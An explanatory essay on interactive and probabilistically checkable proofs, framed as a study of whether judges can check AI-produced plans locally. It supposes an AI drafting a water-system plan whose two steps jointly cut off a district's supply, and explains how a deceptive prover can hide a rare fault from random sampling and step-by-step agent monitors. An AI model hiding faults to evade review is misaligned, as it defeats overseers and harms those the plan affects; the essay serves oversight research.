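# Interactive proofs, probabilistically checkable proofs and whether judgments of harm can be checked locally

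## What it means to check a global claim locally

Computational complexity theory, a branch of computer science, studies how much work different problems take. Part of it deals with proof systems, the procedures by which one party convinces another that a claim is true. From 1985 onwards, researchers in this field showed that a weak checker can test claims made by a far more capable party that may be trying to deceive it. If the evidence is in a suitable form, the checker can read a few randomly chosen pieces and still catch a false claim almost every time.

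One early motive for local checking was distrust of other people's computers. In 1991 Babai, Fortnow, Levin and Szegedy imagined one reliable PC monitoring many supercomputers that run unreliable software, a line that *Verifying Computations Without Reexecuting Them*, a survey in *Communications of the ACM*, uses as its motto. The same worry now applies to AI systems, and AI safety researchers use the term scalable oversight for the problem of supervising models accurately during training as they grow more powerful. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) describe a model that drafts contracts. To label one contract as good or bad, someone has to verify every passage, and human judgment determines what counts as correct. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (October 2026) describes a model that must work out from hundreds of pages of records which laws a company has broken.

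Claims of this kind are global, meaning that their truth depends on the whole of a long object. A single fault can make them false, but the reviewer has time to check only some of the parts.

### Prover and verifier

Every proof system has a prover, who argues for the claim, and a verifier, who decides whether to accept it. Goldreich (2008), in *Probabilistic Proof Systems*, points out that distrust of the prover underlies the whole subject, since a verifier who trusted the prover would need no proof. The verifier must therefore rely on its own procedure to avoid being fooled.

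In the standard definition, the prover has unlimited computing power, while the verifier's running time can grow no faster than a fixed power of the claim's length. A verifier that is a person, or a model standing in for one, is usually called a judge.

In *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs*, Sudan (2009) illustrates the arrangement with wine. One person insists that an expensive bottle tastes different from a cheap one, and a sceptical friend says that the two taste the same. The friend can test the claim, which a written argument would hardly settle, by pouring a glass from one of the bottles at random, out of sight, and asking which it is. A taster who can tell the wines apart will name the right one every time. Someone who is guessing has a one-half chance of being wrong on each glass, and would get ten in a row right about once in 1,024 attempts.

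The test has the two properties that any proof system needs, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that a prover can get the verifier to accept any true claim. Soundness means that the verifier rejects false claims with high probability, whatever the prover does. Both are needed, because a verifier that accepted everything would be complete and one that rejected everything would be sound. Goldreich's definition requires the verifier to always accept a true claim from a prover who follows the protocol, and to reject a false one with probability at least 1/2. If the verifier repeats the procedure *k* times, the chance that it accepts a false claim every time is at most 2<sup>−*k*</sup>.

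Some chance of error therefore always remains, though the verifier can make it arbitrarily small. Goldreich compares this to proof beyond reasonable doubt, and cites cross-examination as an everyday example of an interactive proof. He also explains that the verifier has to toss coins because a prover who can predict the questions can prepare convincing answers in advance, as a taster could if her friend always poured the expensive wine first.

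A local check reads only a small part of a proof, transcript or plan. Arora, in *How NP Got a New Definition*, uses "local checkability" for the ability to verify global properties by a few random spot checks. The pieces read may be far apart. A check that compares line 3 with line 9,000 is still local because it reads only two lines.

### A maintenance plan with 1,024 steps

Suppose a city wants to overhaul its water system over eighteen months. An AI system draws up a plan of 1,024 steps and claims that carrying it out will do no harm. The AI is the prover, and the judge is an engineer who can assess any step she reads but doesn't have time to read them all.

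One pumping station has two pumps. In the spring, step 307 sends pump A to the manufacturer for a rebuild. In the autumn, step 811 shuts down pump B to replace a valve, long before the step that puts pump A back. The station then pumps nothing, and the district that depends on it loses its supply.

Each step looks reasonable on its own, because water engineers expect pumps to go out of service. The Illinois Pollution Control Board's *Section 604.1210 Pumps*, for instance, requires every station to have at least two pumps and to be able to meet the community's maximum demand with any one of them out of service. Under such a rule, step 307 is harmless because pump B can meet the demand. Step 811 would also be harmless if pump A were running, but the text of step 811 doesn't mention pump A.

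### Why random sampling fails

The judge could save work by reading some of the steps and trusting the rest. We can assume, in the judge's favour, that the conflict shows in a single step, so that anyone who reads step 811 can see that it is wrong. If the judge picks *k* different steps at random out of *N* = 1,024, the chance that step 811 is among them is *k*/*N*.

If one of a plan's 1,024 steps is bad and a judge checks twenty at random, her chance of finding it is 20/1,024, or about 2 percent. To be 99 percent sure of finding it, she must read 1,014 steps, all but ten. Even to reach the rejection probability of one half in Goldreich's definition, she must read 512. The check has perfect completeness, since a plan with no bad step always passes, but its soundness is very poor.

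The real plan is worse than this, because neither step is wrong by itself. The judge has to draw both step 307 and step 811, and then notice that they conflict. The chance of drawing both in a sample of *k* steps is

*k*(*k* − 1) / *N*(*N* − 1),

which for twenty checks comes to about 0.036 percent, or one audit in some 2,750. For 99 percent confidence she would have to read 1,019 steps. Checking random pairs of steps does not rescue her either, as the plan contains 523,776 pairs and only one of them is at fault.

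Formal mathematics has the same difficulty. Sudan notes that one can build a "proof" of any false statement with a single, subtly hidden error, as in the familiar demonstrations that 1 = 2. In his next example, the claim is that some choice of yes-or-no values meets every condition in a logical formula. The formula has up to *n* conditions, each involving three values, and the proof is a list of all the values. A verifier who picks one condition at random needs to read only three bits of the proof. If the claim is false, every list breaks at least one condition, so this check catches the falsehood with probability at least 1/*n*. The guarantee cannot be much stronger, because for many false claims there is a list that breaks only one condition. Repeating the check *k* times multiplies the probability by roughly *k* while that probability is small, and multiplies the amount of reading by *k*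 as well.

Sampling does work when faults are common. If a share δ of the positions is wrong and the verifier makes *k* independent random checks, it finds at least one fault with probability

1 − (1 − δ)<sup>*k*</sup>.

Suppose that at least 10 percent of the steps in any harmful plan had to be visibly wrong, which for the water plan means 103 steps or more. Then 44 checks would give 99 percent confidence, since 0.9<sup>44</sup> is just under 0.01. The number of checks needed does not depend on the plan's length, so 44 would also be enough for a plan of a million steps if at least a tenth of them were visibly wrong.

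Engineers use this arithmetic to audit remote storage. In *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, Ateniese, Burns and colleagues consider a client who has stored a file of 10,000 blocks on an untrusted server. If the server has corrupted 1 percent of the blocks, the client can detect this with more than 99 percent probability by checking about 460 random blocks. Such spot checks will not find the corruption of a single byte, even though one altered bit may ruin an encrypted file. *Verifying Computations Without Reexecuting Them* makes the same point about audits of outsourced computing, which depend on wrong outputs being relatively frequent if they occur at all.

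An adversary has good reason to make faults rare. Setty, Blumberg and Walfish (2011), in *Toward practical and unconditional verification of remote computations*, observe that a machine that understands a computation better than its client does can alter a few strategic bits and escape the audit. One altered bit in an intermediate step will probably go unnoticed unless the audit covers nearly everything, in which case the client might as well redo the work. A prover who wanted to cut off the district's water could do so by altering only a few steps of the plan.

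Ateniese and colleagues deal with small corruptions by having the client add redundant data to the file before handing it over. The client uses an error-correcting code, which allows damaged parts of the file to be reconstructed from the rest, so it can repair minor damage. To cause damage beyond repair, the server has to corrupt many blocks, which random sampling easily detects. According to their analysis, with reasonable settings, this lowers the probability of a successful attack from about 10<sup>−2</sup> to about 10<sup>−10</sup>.

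The storage client starts with the correct file and encodes it itself, an advantage that the judge of a plan lacks. In a proof system, the untrusted prover writes the evidence. Arora gives the example of a proof several thousand pages long that is invalid because of one bad line. Asking the mathematician to repeat the bad line on every page would not help, because he could submit a proof that does not repeat it and is still invalid.

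### Ways around the lone error

Researchers have found three remedies. The verifier can question the prover over several rounds, so that each answer limits what the prover can consistently say next. The verifier can instead require the proof in an encoding that turns any false claim into errors at a large share of the positions. Or a second prover, with interests opposed to the first's, can point to the flaw, so that the verifier has only one small dispute to decide.

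The last of these is the easiest to picture for the water plan. A rival system whose goal was to make the plan fail would point out that steps 307 and 811 conflict, and the engineer could confirm it by reading just those two lines. Sampling takes more reading, almost entirely because the engineer doesn't know where to look.

### Evaluators who see only a part

How far such methods extend matters for any arrangement that divides a large task among several AI systems. Eric Drexler proposed one called "open agency", in which generative models produce a range of plans, other systems criticise and compare them, and still others carry out the chosen actions in small steps. His later essay *Role Architectures: Applying LLMs to Consequential Tasks* gives each system a bounded task with designated inputs and leaves the choice among plans to people. Drexler expects this division to limit the harm that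 any one badly behaved system can do, because others can review its proposals and revise the plan as results come in.

An evaluator in this scheme can be given the whole plan, but its designated input may be only a part if the plan is too long for one evaluator, some of it is confidential, or the organisation prefers specialists. Drexler remarks that a division of labour does not imply a division of competence, so a very capable model can fill every role, but it still cannot assess steps it never receives. If 32 evaluators each get 32 steps of the water plan at random, the chance that the same evaluator gets both step 307 and step 811 is 31/1,023, or about 3 percent. In the other 97 percent of cases, all 32 can approve their shares and be right about what they read.

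Work on AI agents, systems that act through tools such as file access and email, describes similar failures in much shorter sequences. *SafetyDrift* (2026) defines safety drift as a series of actions that each look safe in their immediate context but together violate a safety requirement. For example, an agent reads an internal document that contains credentials and then sends an email. A monitor that assesses each action independently passes both, and the result is a data leak. The runs in its experiments were typically only 2 to 25 steps long. *PASTABench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,139 multi-turn agent runs, stresses that a verdict on the finished sequence comes too late to prevent harm. In the water plan, someone has to connect the two steps before the autumn shutdown.

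A monitor that reviews one action at a time performs a particularly narrow kind of local check. A check that read steps 307 and 811 together would also be local, and it would find the fault. So even though step-by-step review fails, a better choice of small checks might still work. The theorems allow a few local checks to settle a claim only if its steps take a certain form and the verifier already knows certain things needed to test them. Whether small checks could detect a harmful plan depends on what exactly these requirements are and whether the claim "this plan is harmful" meets them.

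## Interactive proofs, 1985–1990: questioning a single prover

The oldest of these theorems concern a verifier that questions one prover over several rounds. They extend the idea of a written proof, which computer scientists formalize as the class NP. A claim belongs to NP if, whenever it is true, it has a proof that a computer can check in time bounded by a fixed power of the claim's length. For example, the claim that a sudoku has a solution belongs to NP, because a filled-in grid proves it and is quick to check.

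A short proof that something does not exist is much harder to write than a short proof that it does. Babai, in *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction*, illustrates this with a fable in which King Arthur asks the magician Merlin to seat 150 quarrelsome knights around a table so that neighbours get along. Merlin can prove that such a seating exists by writing it down. If there is none, he can see that at once, but the obvious proof lists every possible seating and marks the fault in each, and Arthur could not read that list in the lifetime of the universe.

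### Random questions and a small chance of error

Two groups independently proposed a broader notion of proof in 1985. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff contrasted proofs that can be "written down in a book" with proofs that can be "explained in class". A lecturer only has to answer the questions students ask, whereas the author of a book has to answer all possible questions in advance.

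In their definition, the verifier tosses coins in secret, sends questions that may depend on the results, and must finish in polynomial time. Completeness requires it to accept a true claim of *n* symbols with probability at least 1 − 1/*n*<sup>*k*</sup>, and soundness requires it to accept a false one with probability at most 1/*n*<sup>*k*</sup>. Both bounds must hold for every fixed power *k* once *n* is large enough. The verifier needs to trust only the randomness of its own coins.

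In László Babai's version, the Arthur–Merlin game, the prover, Merlin, can see the coin flips of the verifier, Arthur. Merlin must have at least a 2/3 chance of convincing Arthur of a true claim and at most a 1/3 chance of convincing him of a false one. The exact thresholds matter little, because Arthur can repeat the game and go by the majority of the results. Babai and Moran (1988) report a theorem of Goldwasser and Sipser that exactly the same claims can be proved whether the coin flips are secret or visible to the prover.

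Babai and Moran describe the new standard as proof by "overwhelming statistical evidence". Their example is a test of whether a 300-digit number is prime. If the number is not prime, each run of the test has a better than even chance of detecting this, so the chance that the number passes 1,000 independent runs is below 2<sup>−1000</sup>. They consider this much safer than relying on a published proof thousands of pages long, in which an oversight is very likely.

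The evidence from an interactive proof is hard to pass on, because a reader of the transcript can't be sure that the questions were random. Proofs that are written down in full and then sampled avoid this problem, since each new reader can choose at random which parts to check.

Interactive proofs need both random questions and a chance of error to go beyond NP. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson point out in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that a verifier that tosses no coins can be convinced only of claims in NP, because the prover can predict its questions and write down the whole conversation in advance. The same limit applies to a verifier that tosses coins but must never accept a false claim.

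### Telling two graphs apart

Goldreich and colleagues also gave the best-known example of a claim that is easier to prove with interaction. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some pairs of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles both have six points and six lines, but they are not isomorphic.

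For large graphs, a prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by giving the relabelling. Nobody knows of a short written proof for the opposite claim that works for every pair of graphs. With interaction, the proof is simple:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs, shuffles its labels at random and sends the result to the prover.
2. The prover replies with the graph that it came from.
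3. The verifier accepts if the answer matches the coin.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, a prover with unlimited computing power can always answer correctly. If they are isomorphic, a shuffled copy of one looks exactly like a shuffled copy of the other, so the prover can only guess. As in the wine test, repetition exposes the guessing, because the chance of being right about twenty shuffled graphs in a row is less than one in a million.

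The trick suits claims that two things differ, but it does not obviously help Merlin with his knights. Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992) recall in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* that theorists generally expected interactive proofs to work for little beyond NP and, in particular, not to be able to prove that a hard problem has no solution.

### From logic to polynomials

That view changed on 13 December 1989, when Lance Fortnow circulated a short document by e-mail in which he, Carsten Lund, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan gave an interactive proof for the value of a matrix's permanent. The permanent is the same sum of products as the determinant but without the minus signs, and it is far harder to compute. Lund and colleagues credit Babai and Fortnow, and separately Adi Shamir, with adapting the method to logical formulas. The adapted version is now called the sum-check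 protocol.

The adaptation relies on arithmetisation, which turns a logical formula into a polynomial. Write true as 1 and false as 0. Then NOT *x* becomes 1 − *x*, and *x* AND *y* becomes the product *xy*, which is 1 only when both are 1. These two rules are enough, because *x* OR *y* means the same as NOT (NOT *x* AND NOT *y*), which becomes

1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*) = *x* + *y* − *xy*.

On inputs of 0 and 1, the polynomial gives the same answers as the formula, so the sum of its values over all such inputs is the number of inputs that make the formula true. The claim that the formula has no solution becomes the claim that this sum is 0. But with 100 variables, the sum has 2<sup>100</sup> terms, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, too many for the verifier to add up.

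Unlike the formula, the polynomial also has values at other numbers. To keep these numbers small, the protocol works in a finite field. The field of 101 elements, for example, consists of the numbers from 0 to 100, and every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 101, so 60 + 50 = 9. Because 101 is prime, the usual rules of algebra still hold. In particular, a polynomial in one variable of degree *d*, meaning that its highest power is *d*, is zero at no more than *d* points unless it is zero everywhere.

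It follows that two different polynomials of degree at most *d* agree at no more than *d* points, since their difference is zero wherever they agree. For instance, two different straight lines meet at most once. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma extends this to several variables. If a verifier picks a value for each variable at random from a field of *p* elements, two different polynomials of total degree at most *d* agree at those values with probability at most *d*/*p*.

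Replacing formulas with polynomials over a finite field makes rare errors common. The formula "*x*<sub>1</sub> AND *x*<sub>2</sub> AND … AND *x*<sub>10</sub>" is true for only one of its 1,024 inputs, so a verifier who tries one random input has a 1 in 1,024 chance of noticing that it differs from a formula that is always false. The corresponding polynomials are *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>…*x*<sub>10</sub> and 0. Over the field of 101 elements, the product is nonzero unless one of the variables is 0, so the two polynomials differ at about 90 percent of all points. In a larger field, the share is closer to 100 percent.

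### The sum-check protocol

The prover claims that a polynomial *g* in *n* variables, which both parties know, adds up to *H* over all inputs of 0 and 1. The protocol removes one variable from the sum in each round:

1. The prover sends a polynomial *g*<sub>1</sub>(*X*) in a single variable. It should be the result of leaving *x*<sub>1</sub> open, as *X*, and summing *g* over all 0/1 values of the other variables.
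2. The verifier checks that *g*<sub>1</sub>(0) + *g*<sub>1</sub>(1) = *H*, because *x*<sub>1</sub> is 0 in half of the original terms and 1 in the other half. It then draws a random number *r*<sub>1</sub> from the field and sends it to the prover.
3. The prover now has to defend a smaller claim: with *x*<sub>1</sub> fixed at *r*<sub>1</sub>, the sum over the remaining variables is *g*<sub>1</sub>(*r*<sub>1</sub>). The two parties treat *x*<sub>2</sub> in the same way, then *x*<sub>3</sub>, and so on.
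4. After *n* rounds there is nothing left to sum. The prover's last claim is that *g*(*r*<sub>1</sub>, …, *r*<sub>*n*</sub>) equals a particular number, and the verifier computes this value itself.

### A worked example

One example is *g* = *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>3</sub> over the field of 101 elements. Each product equals 1 for two of the eight 0/1 inputs and 0 for the rest, so the true sum is 4.

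An honest prover keeps *x*<sub>1</sub> as a variable *X* and sums over the four settings of *x*<sub>2</sub> and *x*<sub>3</sub>. The settings with *x*<sub>2</sub> = 0 contribute nothing. The other two contribute *X* and *X* + 1, so the first message is 2*X* + 1. The verifier checks that this polynomial's values at 0 and 1, which are 1 and 3, add up to 4.

Suppose the verifier draws 5. The value of 2*X* + 1 at 5 is 11, so the prover must show that *g*(5, *x*<sub>2</sub>, *x*<sub>3</sub>) adds up to 11. It sends 11*X*, whose values at 0 and 1 are 0 and 11, which add up to 11. The verifier draws 10, so the prover must now show that *g*(5, 10, *x*<sub>3</sub>) adds up to 110, which is 9 in this field. In the third round the prover sends 10*X* + 50, whose values at 0 and 1 are 50 and 60, which again add up to 9. The verifier draws 7, so the last claim is that *g*(5, 10, 7) is 120, or 19. The verifier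 computes 5 × 10 + 10 × 7, gets the same result and accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims a sum of 5. It cannot send 2*X* + 1, because the values of that polynomial add up to 4 and the verifier would reject at once. It has to send a different line, and two different lines meet at no more than one point. Unless the verifier draws that point, the prover must defend another false claim. Here is one possible run with the same random numbers as before.

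| Round | Claimed sum | Message sent | True polynomial | The two agree only at | Number drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3*X* + 1 | 2*X* + 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 16 | 12*X* + 2 | 11*X* | 99 | 10 |
| 3 | 21 | 11*X* + 5 | 10*X* + 50 | 45 | 7 |

Every message passes the addition check, but after the third round the prover is committed to the claim that *g*(5, 10, 7) is 82. The verifier computes the value, gets 19, and rejects.

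The prover could have escaped detection only if the verifier had drawn 0 in the first round, 99 in the second or 45 in the third. Other lies would change these numbers, but there would still be at most one per round. The chance of escape is therefore at most 1/101 per round and 3/101 overall, or about 3 percent. In general, it is at most *nd*/*p* for *n* variables, a field of *p* elements and messages of degree at most *d*. The verifier can make this negligible by choosing a large prime. With a prime near 2<sup>61</sup>, the bound in this example would be about 10<sup>−18</sup>.

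The prover must send each polynomial before it learns the next random number. If it had known that the first number would be 5, it could have sent 58*X* + 24. The values of this line at 0 and 1 add up to 5 in the field, and its value at 5 is the correct 11. The prover could then have answered honestly to the end, and the verifier would have accepted a false sum.

The protocol saves no work with only three variables, because the verifier could add up the eight terms itself. With 100 variables, it replaces the addition of some 10<sup>30</sup> terms with 100 short messages and one evaluation of *g*. The prover still has to do the hard computation. Lund and colleagues point out that the prover must answer questions about counting solutions even to prove that a formula has none. They leave open whether a prover that could only tell if solutions exist would be strong enough.

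### IP = PSPACE

After the announcement of 13 December, researchers raced to find out how far the method reached. Shamir won on 26 December with an e-mail with the subject line "IP=PSPACE". IP is the class of claims that have interactive proofs. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, with memory bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. Shamir proved that the two classes are the same in *IP = PSPACE* (1992).

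Researchers already knew that IP could be no larger than PSPACE. To prove the other direction, Shamir needed an interactive proof for formulas of the form "there is an *x* such that for every *y* there is a *z* …". Such a formula describes a game in which two players take turns, and it is true if the first player can always win. Shamir's arithmetisation turns "there is" into a sum over the values 0 and 1, and "for every" into a product.

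Each product can double the degree of the polynomial, so after fifty of them the prover might have to send a message with about 10<sup>15</sup> coefficients. Shamir avoided this by repeatedly replacing variables with new copies, so that no variable passes through more than two "for every" steps. Babai explains that this at most squares the length of the formula and keeps the degree roughly proportional to the original length. The numbers can also become enormous, so the prover first announces a suitable prime and both sides do their arithmetic modulo that prime.

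In *Lecture 14*, Barrington and Maciel (2000) call the result surprising because a verifier that tosses coins is as useful as a clever opponent. Such a verifier can check exactly the claims that a game between two skilled players can settle.

### What the last check requires

The protocol depends on the verifier being able to compute one value for itself at the end. In the example, it had to evaluate *g* at 5, 10 and 7. These are not truth values, so "5 AND 10" has no meaning in logic, but the verifier could multiply 5 by 10 instead because it had the claim written out as a formula. Lund and colleagues note that their theorem does not carry over to claims that depend on an oracle, a black box that answers questions but supplies no formula.

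Without such a formula, the verifier might be able to evaluate the claim only at 0 and 1, and would have to choose randomly between those two values. A prover who overstated the sum by 1 could then put the whole error into one half of the sum in every round. Each time, the verifier would have a 1/2 chance of picking the other half, where the prover's claims were all true. With ten variables, the lie would reach the last check with probability 1/1,024, the same as the chance of finding the one bad step in a 1,024-step plan by reading a single step at random.

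## Probabilistically checkable proofs, from 1990: encoding a proof so that a few bits reveal an error

In the sum-check protocol, the prover can fit each answer to everything the verifier has asked so far. To prevent this, Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Kilian and Wigderson proposed in 1988 that the verifier question two provers. The provers may agree on a strategy beforehand but cannot communicate once the questions begin, like suspects interviewed in separate rooms.

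### Two provers and one fixed table

In 1990 Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that MIP = NEXP in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*. MIP is the class of claims that have multi-prover interactive proofs. NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time) is the class of claims whose written proofs may be exponentially long. A claim of 100 symbols might need a proof of 2<sup>100</sup> symbols, which nobody could write down, yet a verifier with two provers can check the claim in polynomial time. Some problems in NEXP are provably too hard for any polynomial-time algorithm. Nobody has proved the same of any problem in PSPACE, the class of claims that a single prover can prove.

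The extra power comes from a cross-check. The verifier asks one prover all its questions, then asks the other prover one of them, chosen at random. The second prover receives only that question, so its answer cannot depend on the rest, and its answers to all possible questions form a fixed table. If the verifier asks 100 questions and the first prover departs from the table even once, the cross-check has at least a 1 in 100 chance of finding the mismatch. Over 1,000 repetitions, the chance that such mismatches go undetected every time is at most about 1 in 23,000.

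A fixed table with one entry for every possible question is a kind of written proof. Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser had already shown that a claim has a multi-prover proof exactly when it has a table, perhaps exponentially long, that a verifier can check by looking up a manageable number of entries. Babai, Fortnow and Lund attribute the jump from PSPACE to NEXP solely to the fact that a table, unlike a prover, cannot adapt to the questions.

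The table also changes the last step of the sum-check protocol, in which the verifier had to evaluate a polynomial at random numbers. In the two-prover version, part of that polynomial comes from a written proof, a list of zeros and ones too long for the verifier to read. The provers extend this list to a polynomial that also has values at other numbers, and the verifier looks up the values it needs. The verifier still needs a formula for the rules the proof must obey.

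The verifier must also check that the table holds the values of a suitable low-degree polynomial. It would almost certainly miss a few altered entries among so many, so it can establish only that the table agrees with such a polynomial at nearly every point. Two different low-degree polynomials disagree at most points, so only one can fit the table that closely, and the verifier can treat the few deviations as errors.

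### Transparent proofs

Proofs of exponential length are impractical to write. In *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* (1991), Babai, Fortnow and colleagues made the method work for proofs of ordinary length. One of their examples was the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof ran to about 15,000 pages by one estimate. A large team had proved its many lemmas, and Babai and his colleagues doubted that any one person had checked all the parts.

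They showed that a computer can rewrite any formal proof in a "transparent" form, which a verifier can check in time bounded by a fixed power of the logarithm of the proof's length. Logarithms grow slowly, so even the logarithm of the number of particles in the visible universe is under 300. The rewriting lengthens a proof of *N* symbols to about *N*<sup>1+ε</sup> symbols, where ε can be any positive number. With ε = 0.1, a proof of a billion symbols would grow to about eight billion. A smaller ε keeps the proof shorter but increases the verifier's running time.

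The rewriting first makes every error local. Any formal proof can be treated as the history of a computer's run, with one record for each moment. Each record also gives the last time the computer used the same memory cell. A false history must contain either a step that is wrong in itself or two contradictory records, such as a cell that receives a 0 and is later read as 1. The two records may be millions of lines apart, so Babai and colleagues compare the history with a second copy sorted by time of last use, which brings contradictory records together.

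Steps 307 and 811 of the water plan contradict each other in a similar way, and sorting the plan by pumping station would put them side by side. Sorting a computer's records by memory cell exposes every conflict, because one step can affect a later one only through memory, and the records show which cells each step used. Sorting a plan may miss conflicts unless its authors have listed every way one step can affect another.

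After sorting, there may still be a single bad pair of records among billions of good ones. Babai and colleagues therefore turn the history into a polynomial and write out tables of its values and of the partial sums that a sum-check prover would send. They then encode all of this with an error-correcting code. By their analysis, if the original tables contain even one wrong bit, the encoded version differs from every correct proof in more than 10 percent of its positions.

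### The PCP theorem

In 1992 Arora and Safra proposed measuring such proofs by the number of coins the verifier tosses and the number of bits it reads. The journal version, *Probabilistic Checking of Proofs* (Arora and Safra, 1998), defines PCP(*r*, *q*), short for probabilistically checkable proofs, as the class of claims that a polynomial-time verifier can check by tossing on the order of *r* coins and reading on the order of *q* bits of the proof. In this notation, NP is PCP(0, poly(*n*)), since the verifier of an ordinary proof tosses no coins and may read the whole proof.

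Within about a year, several groups lowered both the number of random bits used and the number of bits read. Feige, Goldwasser, Lovász, Safra and Szegedy brought both close to the logarithm of the claim's length. Arora and Safra reduced the random bits to the logarithm and the bits read to below it. Arora, Lund, Motwani, Sudan and Szegedy then showed that the number of bits read can stay constant as the claim gets longer.

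| Result | Random bits, in order of size | Bits read, in order of size |
|---|---|---|
| Babai and colleagues, 1991 | a power of log *n* | a power of log *n* |
| Feige and colleagues, 1991 | log *n* · log log *n* | log *n* · log log *n* |
| Arora and Safra, 1992 | log *n* | just above √(log *n*) |
| Arora, Lund and colleagues, 1992 | log *n* | constant |

The last line is the PCP theorem, NP = PCP(log *n*, 1). Written out in full, it means that for every problem in NP there are constants *c* and *q* and a polynomial-time verifier with these properties:

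- For a claim of *n* symbols, the verifier reads the claim, tosses at most *c* log *n* coins and reads at most *q* bits of the proof.
- If the claim is true, there is a proof that the verifier accepts however the coins fall.
- If the claim is false, the verifier accepts any proof with probability less than 1/2.

Conversely, any problem with such a verifier is in NP. The constant *q* does not depend on the length of the claim or the proof. Seven independent runs reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to below 1 percent, and the verifier reads at most 7*q* bits in total.

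Limiting the number of coin tosses keeps the proof short. With *c* log<sub>2</sub> *n* tosses there are only *n*<sup>*c*</sup> possible outcomes, so the verifier can look at no more than *q* · *n*<sup>*c*</sup> different bits, and the prover can leave out the rest. Arora and Safra show that the number of tosses and the number of bits read cannot both fall below the order of log *n* unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem with quickly checkable solutions could also be solved quickly.

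### A table of parities

A three-bit message is enough to show how an encoding spreads an error. The parity of a set of bits is their sum modulo 2, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. The encoding lists the parity of each of the eight subsets of the message's bits, including the empty one. Here are the tables for 101 and 111, which differ only in their middle bit.

| Bits added | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
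|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message 101 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Message 111 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The tables disagree in the four entries that include bit 2. For messages of any length, the tables of two different messages disagree in exactly half of their entries. This is because the messages differ in at least one bit, and each subset that contains that bit can be paired with the same subset without it. Adding the bit changes the parity for one message and not the other, so the two tables agree on one member of each pair and disagree on the other.

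A prover might fill in the table with values that are not the parities of any message. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld devised a test for this that reads three entries. The verifier picks two subsets at random and forms a third from the bits that belong to exactly one of them. In a genuine table, the entries for the first two subsets add up to the entry for the third, because any bit they share is counted twice and cancels. For example, {1, 2} and {2, 3} give {1, 3}. In the table for 101, the three entries are 1, 1 and 0, and 1 + 1 = 0.

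Suppose the prover changes the entry for {1, 2} from 1 to 0. The verifier can choose its two subsets in 64 ways, and 18 of these expose the change, so one test catches it with probability about 28 percent. In general, if a table differs from every genuine table in at least a share δ of its entries, the test rejects it with probability at least δ. If δ is 10 percent, 44 tests are again enough for 99 percent confidence.

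The test would probably miss one wrong entry in a table of a billion, but that does little harm, because the verifier never has to rely on a particular entry. To find the parity of {1, 3}, it picks a random subset, reads the entries for that subset and for its combination with {1, 3}, and adds the two. Each entry's position, taken alone, is random, so if a share δ of the table is wrong, the sum is wrong with probability at most 2δ.

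### Testing rules through the table

Now let the three bits describe one week at the pumping station. Bit *b*<sub>1</sub> is 1 if pump A runs, *b*<sub>2</sub> is 1 if pump B runs, and *b*<sub>3</sub> is 1 if the district has water. The district has water exactly when at least one pump runs, and the plan must keep it supplied. Modulo 2, where plus and minus are the same, these rules become

*b*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub>*b*<sub>2</sub> + *b*<sub>3</sub> = 0

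*b*<sub>3</sub> + 1 = 0.

The message 101 satisfies both rules. In the week when both pumps are off, the prover has no valid message to encode, because 000 breaks the supply rule and 001 breaks the rule that links water to the pumps.

The parity table contains sums of bits but no products such as *b*<sub>1</sub>*b*<sub>2</sub>. The prover therefore supplies a product table, which lists the parities of all 512 subsets of the nine products *b*<sub>*i*</sub>*b*<sub>*j*</sub>. The verifier runs the three-entry test on this table too. To check that both tables describe the same message, it multiplies two random entries of the parity table and compares the result with the matching entry of the product table. For instance, (*b*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>)(*b*<sub>2</sub> + *b*<sub>3</sub>) must equal the sum of *b*<sub>1</sub>*b*<sub>2</sub>, *b*<sub>1</sub>*b*<sub>3</sub>, *b*<sub>2</sub>*b*<sub>2</sub>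 and *b*<sub>2</sub>*b*<sub>3</sub>.

Instead of checking the rules one by one to find a broken one, the verifier then tosses a coin for each rule and adds up the left-hand sides of those that come up heads. If the message obeys every rule, the total is 0. If it breaks even one, the total is 1 with probability exactly 1/2, however many rules there are, because the coin for that rule decides whether the total changes.

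This check needs only two table entries, however many rules the verifier adds up. The bits in the total form a subset whose parity is one entry in the parity table, and the products form a subset whose parity is one entry in the product table. The verifier works out the constants itself.

A cheating prover can submit tables that are far from the encoding of any message, but the tests of the tables will probably catch it. Or it can submit tables close to a genuine encoding, which commits it to one message, and that message breaks a rule. Arora's mathematician could leave his bad line out of the repeated pages because the pages didn't have to be consistent with one another, but the entries of a parity table do, so a prover cannot confine a fault to a few of them.

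The drawback is the tables' length. *Verifying Computations Without Reexecuting Them*, which describes the same pair, points out that they are exponentially larger than the transcript they encode. A record of three bits a week for the water plan's eighteen months has 234 bits, so its parity table would have more than 10<sup>70</sup> entries, and its product table would have far more.

Arora and Safra introduced the remedy of putting one proof inside another. The outer proof, built from polynomials, is fairly short but requires the verifier to read more than a constant number of bits. For each test the outer verifier might make, the prover adds an inner proof that the test would succeed, and the verifier spot-checks that inner proof instead of running the test. Arora, Lund and colleagues used parity tables only at the innermost level, where the messages are so short that even an exponentially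 longer table is small.

### Three bits, and a second proof of the theorem

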